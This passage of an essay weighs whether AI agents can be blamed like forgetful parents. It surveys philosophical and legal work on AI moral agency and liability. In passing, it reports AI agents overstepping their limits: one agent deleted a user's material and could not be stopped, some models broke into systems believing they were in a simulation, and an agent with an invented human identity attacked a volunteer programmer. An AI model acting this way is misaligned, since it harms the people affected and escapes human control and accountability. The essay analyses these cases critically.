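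The argument explains well why the parent is different. Harrison recognised that he had failed at something he was committed to, and he took the failure as his own. But much of the argument rests on the claim that a model's states have no meaning for the model itself, and it is hard to see what observation could confirm or refute that. Describing a system in terms of probabilities doesn't settle the question, because a description of a parent's neurons would also leave out his commitments, even though he has them.

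List (2025) makes that point in *Can AI systems have free will?* with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that people are made of roughly a hundred trillion mindless cells. List proposes that anything has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those goals and beliefs. We find out whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether treating it as a choosing agent best explains its behaviour. Agents that plan, revise and choose among tools seem reasonable candidates, though List mainly wants to set out the test and does not claim that current systems pass it.

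Meeting List's conditions for free will would not make an AI agent accountable, since free will is at most one precondition of responsibility. The control condition also fits forgetting poorly. When Harrison drove past the turning, his goals and beliefs did not make him do it, because he wanted to stop. List's account therefore explains deliberate acts better than lapses, in both people and AI agents.

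In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) takes a position between Keshet's and List's. Semler argues that an AI system could be a moral agent without being conscious, but that existing systems are not moral agents because they lack mental states and respond too little to moral reasons. This assessment covers systems from early 2025 or before, and the claim about moral reasons may be out of date. Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who are responsible for their acts. If the distinction holds, a future AI agent could do something wrong without being to blame for it. Tannenbaum says roughly the same about forgetful parents, although she avoids the word "wrong".

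Philosophers disagree on this question. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent arguments that AI systems may have beliefs, desires or understanding without consciousness, while *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The arguments in the first paper mostly support only part of what accountability requires. A being might have desires, understand a rule and break it, yet be unable to feel guilt. The kind of blame at issue with parents calls for guilt, so it would not fit such a being.

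*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical objection. It defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to others and may face consequences, but nobody can sue or imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse. Courts fine companies, which can't go to prison or feel remorse either, but a company has money to lose and people in charge of it, while an agent normally has neither.

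### What blaming an agent would do

Blaming a parent like Harrison is a way of telling him that his child had a claim on him. It also makes sense of his guilt and gives his wife something to forgive. Blame, guilt and forgiveness are about the past, and they would be just as appropriate if he could never drive a child again.

Altehenger and colleagues think that blaming an AI system can still be useful. It can register a protest, signal that we hold to the norm the system broke, and start a conversation about that norm, even if only among people. Blame can do all this, but it affects the people who hear it. Yue's complaint may have helped her next session, if the agent did save her rule afterwards, but it didn't change anyone else's copy of the agent.

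Developers can correct an agent by retraining it or changing how it shortens its text, and they can restrict it by taking away its permission to delete. These measures aren't punishments, and developers can use them without deciding whether the agent deserves to be punished. Restoring an agent's permissions isn't forgiveness either. A wife can forgive her husband without evidence about how he will behave in future, but developers should test an agent before giving it back access to an inbox.

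Killoran and Park agree that AI systems cannot be responsible, but they treat public blame as information about what humans did wrong. They sort complaints into three kinds. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the designers explained too little, and "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that an institution gave the system too much authority. Complaints that the system did something unethical suggest a failure that technical repairs alone won't fix. Yue's account mostly fits the second kind, since she couldn't use her phone to stop the agent, and the obvious remedy is a stop command that always works.

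Blaming the machine may let the people behind it escape blame. The philosopher Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an earlier experiment based on publicized AI failures. When the story involved a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, the programmers or the users. Other studies it cites have mixed results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans for the same error, so this evidence doesn't show that machines usually draw blame away from people.

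### Ayres and Balkin's objective standard

The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way to assign liability without deciding what goes on inside an AI system. Much of the law depends on what a person intended or knew. They argue that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so under such rules people could escape liability by using a program to do what they would otherwise do themselves. Ayres and Balkin would use objective standards instead. A court would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would ask whether the people behind it took reasonable care.

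Those people could be liable in several ways. Someone who uses an AI agent would be liable for what it does on their behalf, much as an employer is for an employee. Others could be liable for designing, training or supervising it badly, or for offering it to the public when they should have foreseen harm. The standard of care would depend on the job, so a firm that used AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same high level of care as a human adviser. Nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

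On this approach, the models' belief that they were inside a simulation would not excuse the break-ins. A court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have checked that the internet connection was closed. Yue's case is less clear, because she was both the user and the victim, and the programmers who wrote OpenClaw released it for free.

Rhonda Jewell went to prison under a rule that treated what she knew as irrelevant, and her trial shows why the law usually hesitates to ignore a defendant's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin explain that tests of what a person actually knew or intended protect human liberty. For example, American prosecutors must show that someone who made threats online understood that they were frightening people, because otherwise the fear of a mistaken conviction would keep others from speaking freely. An AI program has no such liberty to protect, so ignoring its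 state of mind is not unfair to it in the way that ignoring Jewell's was unfair to her.

A weakness in the proposal, though, is that the people who pay do have liberty. Where the law requires a human wrongdoer to have acted recklessly or knowingly, Ayres and Balkin would make those who build and run an AI program liable for carelessness. A volunteer who writes free software could face a stricter test for what the software does than for doing the same thing in person. Ayres and Balkin could reply that software acts at a scale no volunteer could match, but that is a reason to regulate only widely used systems.

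Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, dispute the premise about intentions. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI cannot have intentions because it has no mind, so responsibility must always go back to a human. They argue that legal intent has never depended on what happens in a mind. In a well-known American case, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. He still had to sell it, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. So courts could sometimes treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind.

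The disagreement is smaller than the label suggests, because Ayres and Balkin also let courts ascribe intentions to AI programs, and Gervais and Nay also hold human principals responsible for them. The proposal also does not depend on its premise. Even if List is right and some agents really have goals and beliefs, it would still be sensible to ask whether the people who deployed them took care.

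A more serious objection is that there may be nobody to hold liable. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a summary of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that for two thousand years the law has given legal status to nonhuman things, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, by working through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents may act with no identifiable human in that position. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer programmer after he rejected its contribution. The agent had an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. They checked OpenClaw's public record for 20 obstacles to accountability and found 17. They assessed only one system, so it is hard to know how unusual that is.

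Liability can also fall on the wrong person. AIhub discusses researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An employee who nominally supervises an agent could easily become one. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids this only if courts examine the designers as closely as the person nearest the harm.

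*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes dealing with the problem earlier, by designing AI agents to obey the law themselves. That could work even when nobody can find the operator. But an agent can also lose or explain away an instruction to obey the law, so the instruction would need testing over long sessions like any other rule.

### The case for the comparison, and against it

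The comparison is most useful for working out what went wrong. It keeps us from assuming malice when an agent does harm, and it leads us to look for what would have corrected the mistake. It also raises a problem for the capacity view. If a parent is to blame merely for having an ability and failing to use it, then an agent that overlooks a rule still in its text seems blameworthy too. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say what else makes the parent blameworthy, such as a commitment to the child or the ability to feel guilt. Clarke could answer that his view covers only responsible adults, but that leaves open what makes someone responsible.

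One objection to the comparison is that most of what makes forgetful parents so hard to judge is missing from the agent's case. We hesitate over Harrison because he loved his son, he suffers, and nobody seems to have done anything wrong beforehand. We don't know whether an agent cares about anything or can suffer, and someone usually chose how to train it, what to let it do and how much to test it. The puzzle arises only if blame seems fitting when no earlier fault explains the harm. We are less inclined to blame an agent, and the harm it does can more often be traced to an earlier fault.

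A closer human parallel is a day care whose manager knows that one van driver in a hundred will leave a child on board, but sends the drivers out without a checklist. The manager would be at fault whether or not the driver who forgot is to blame.
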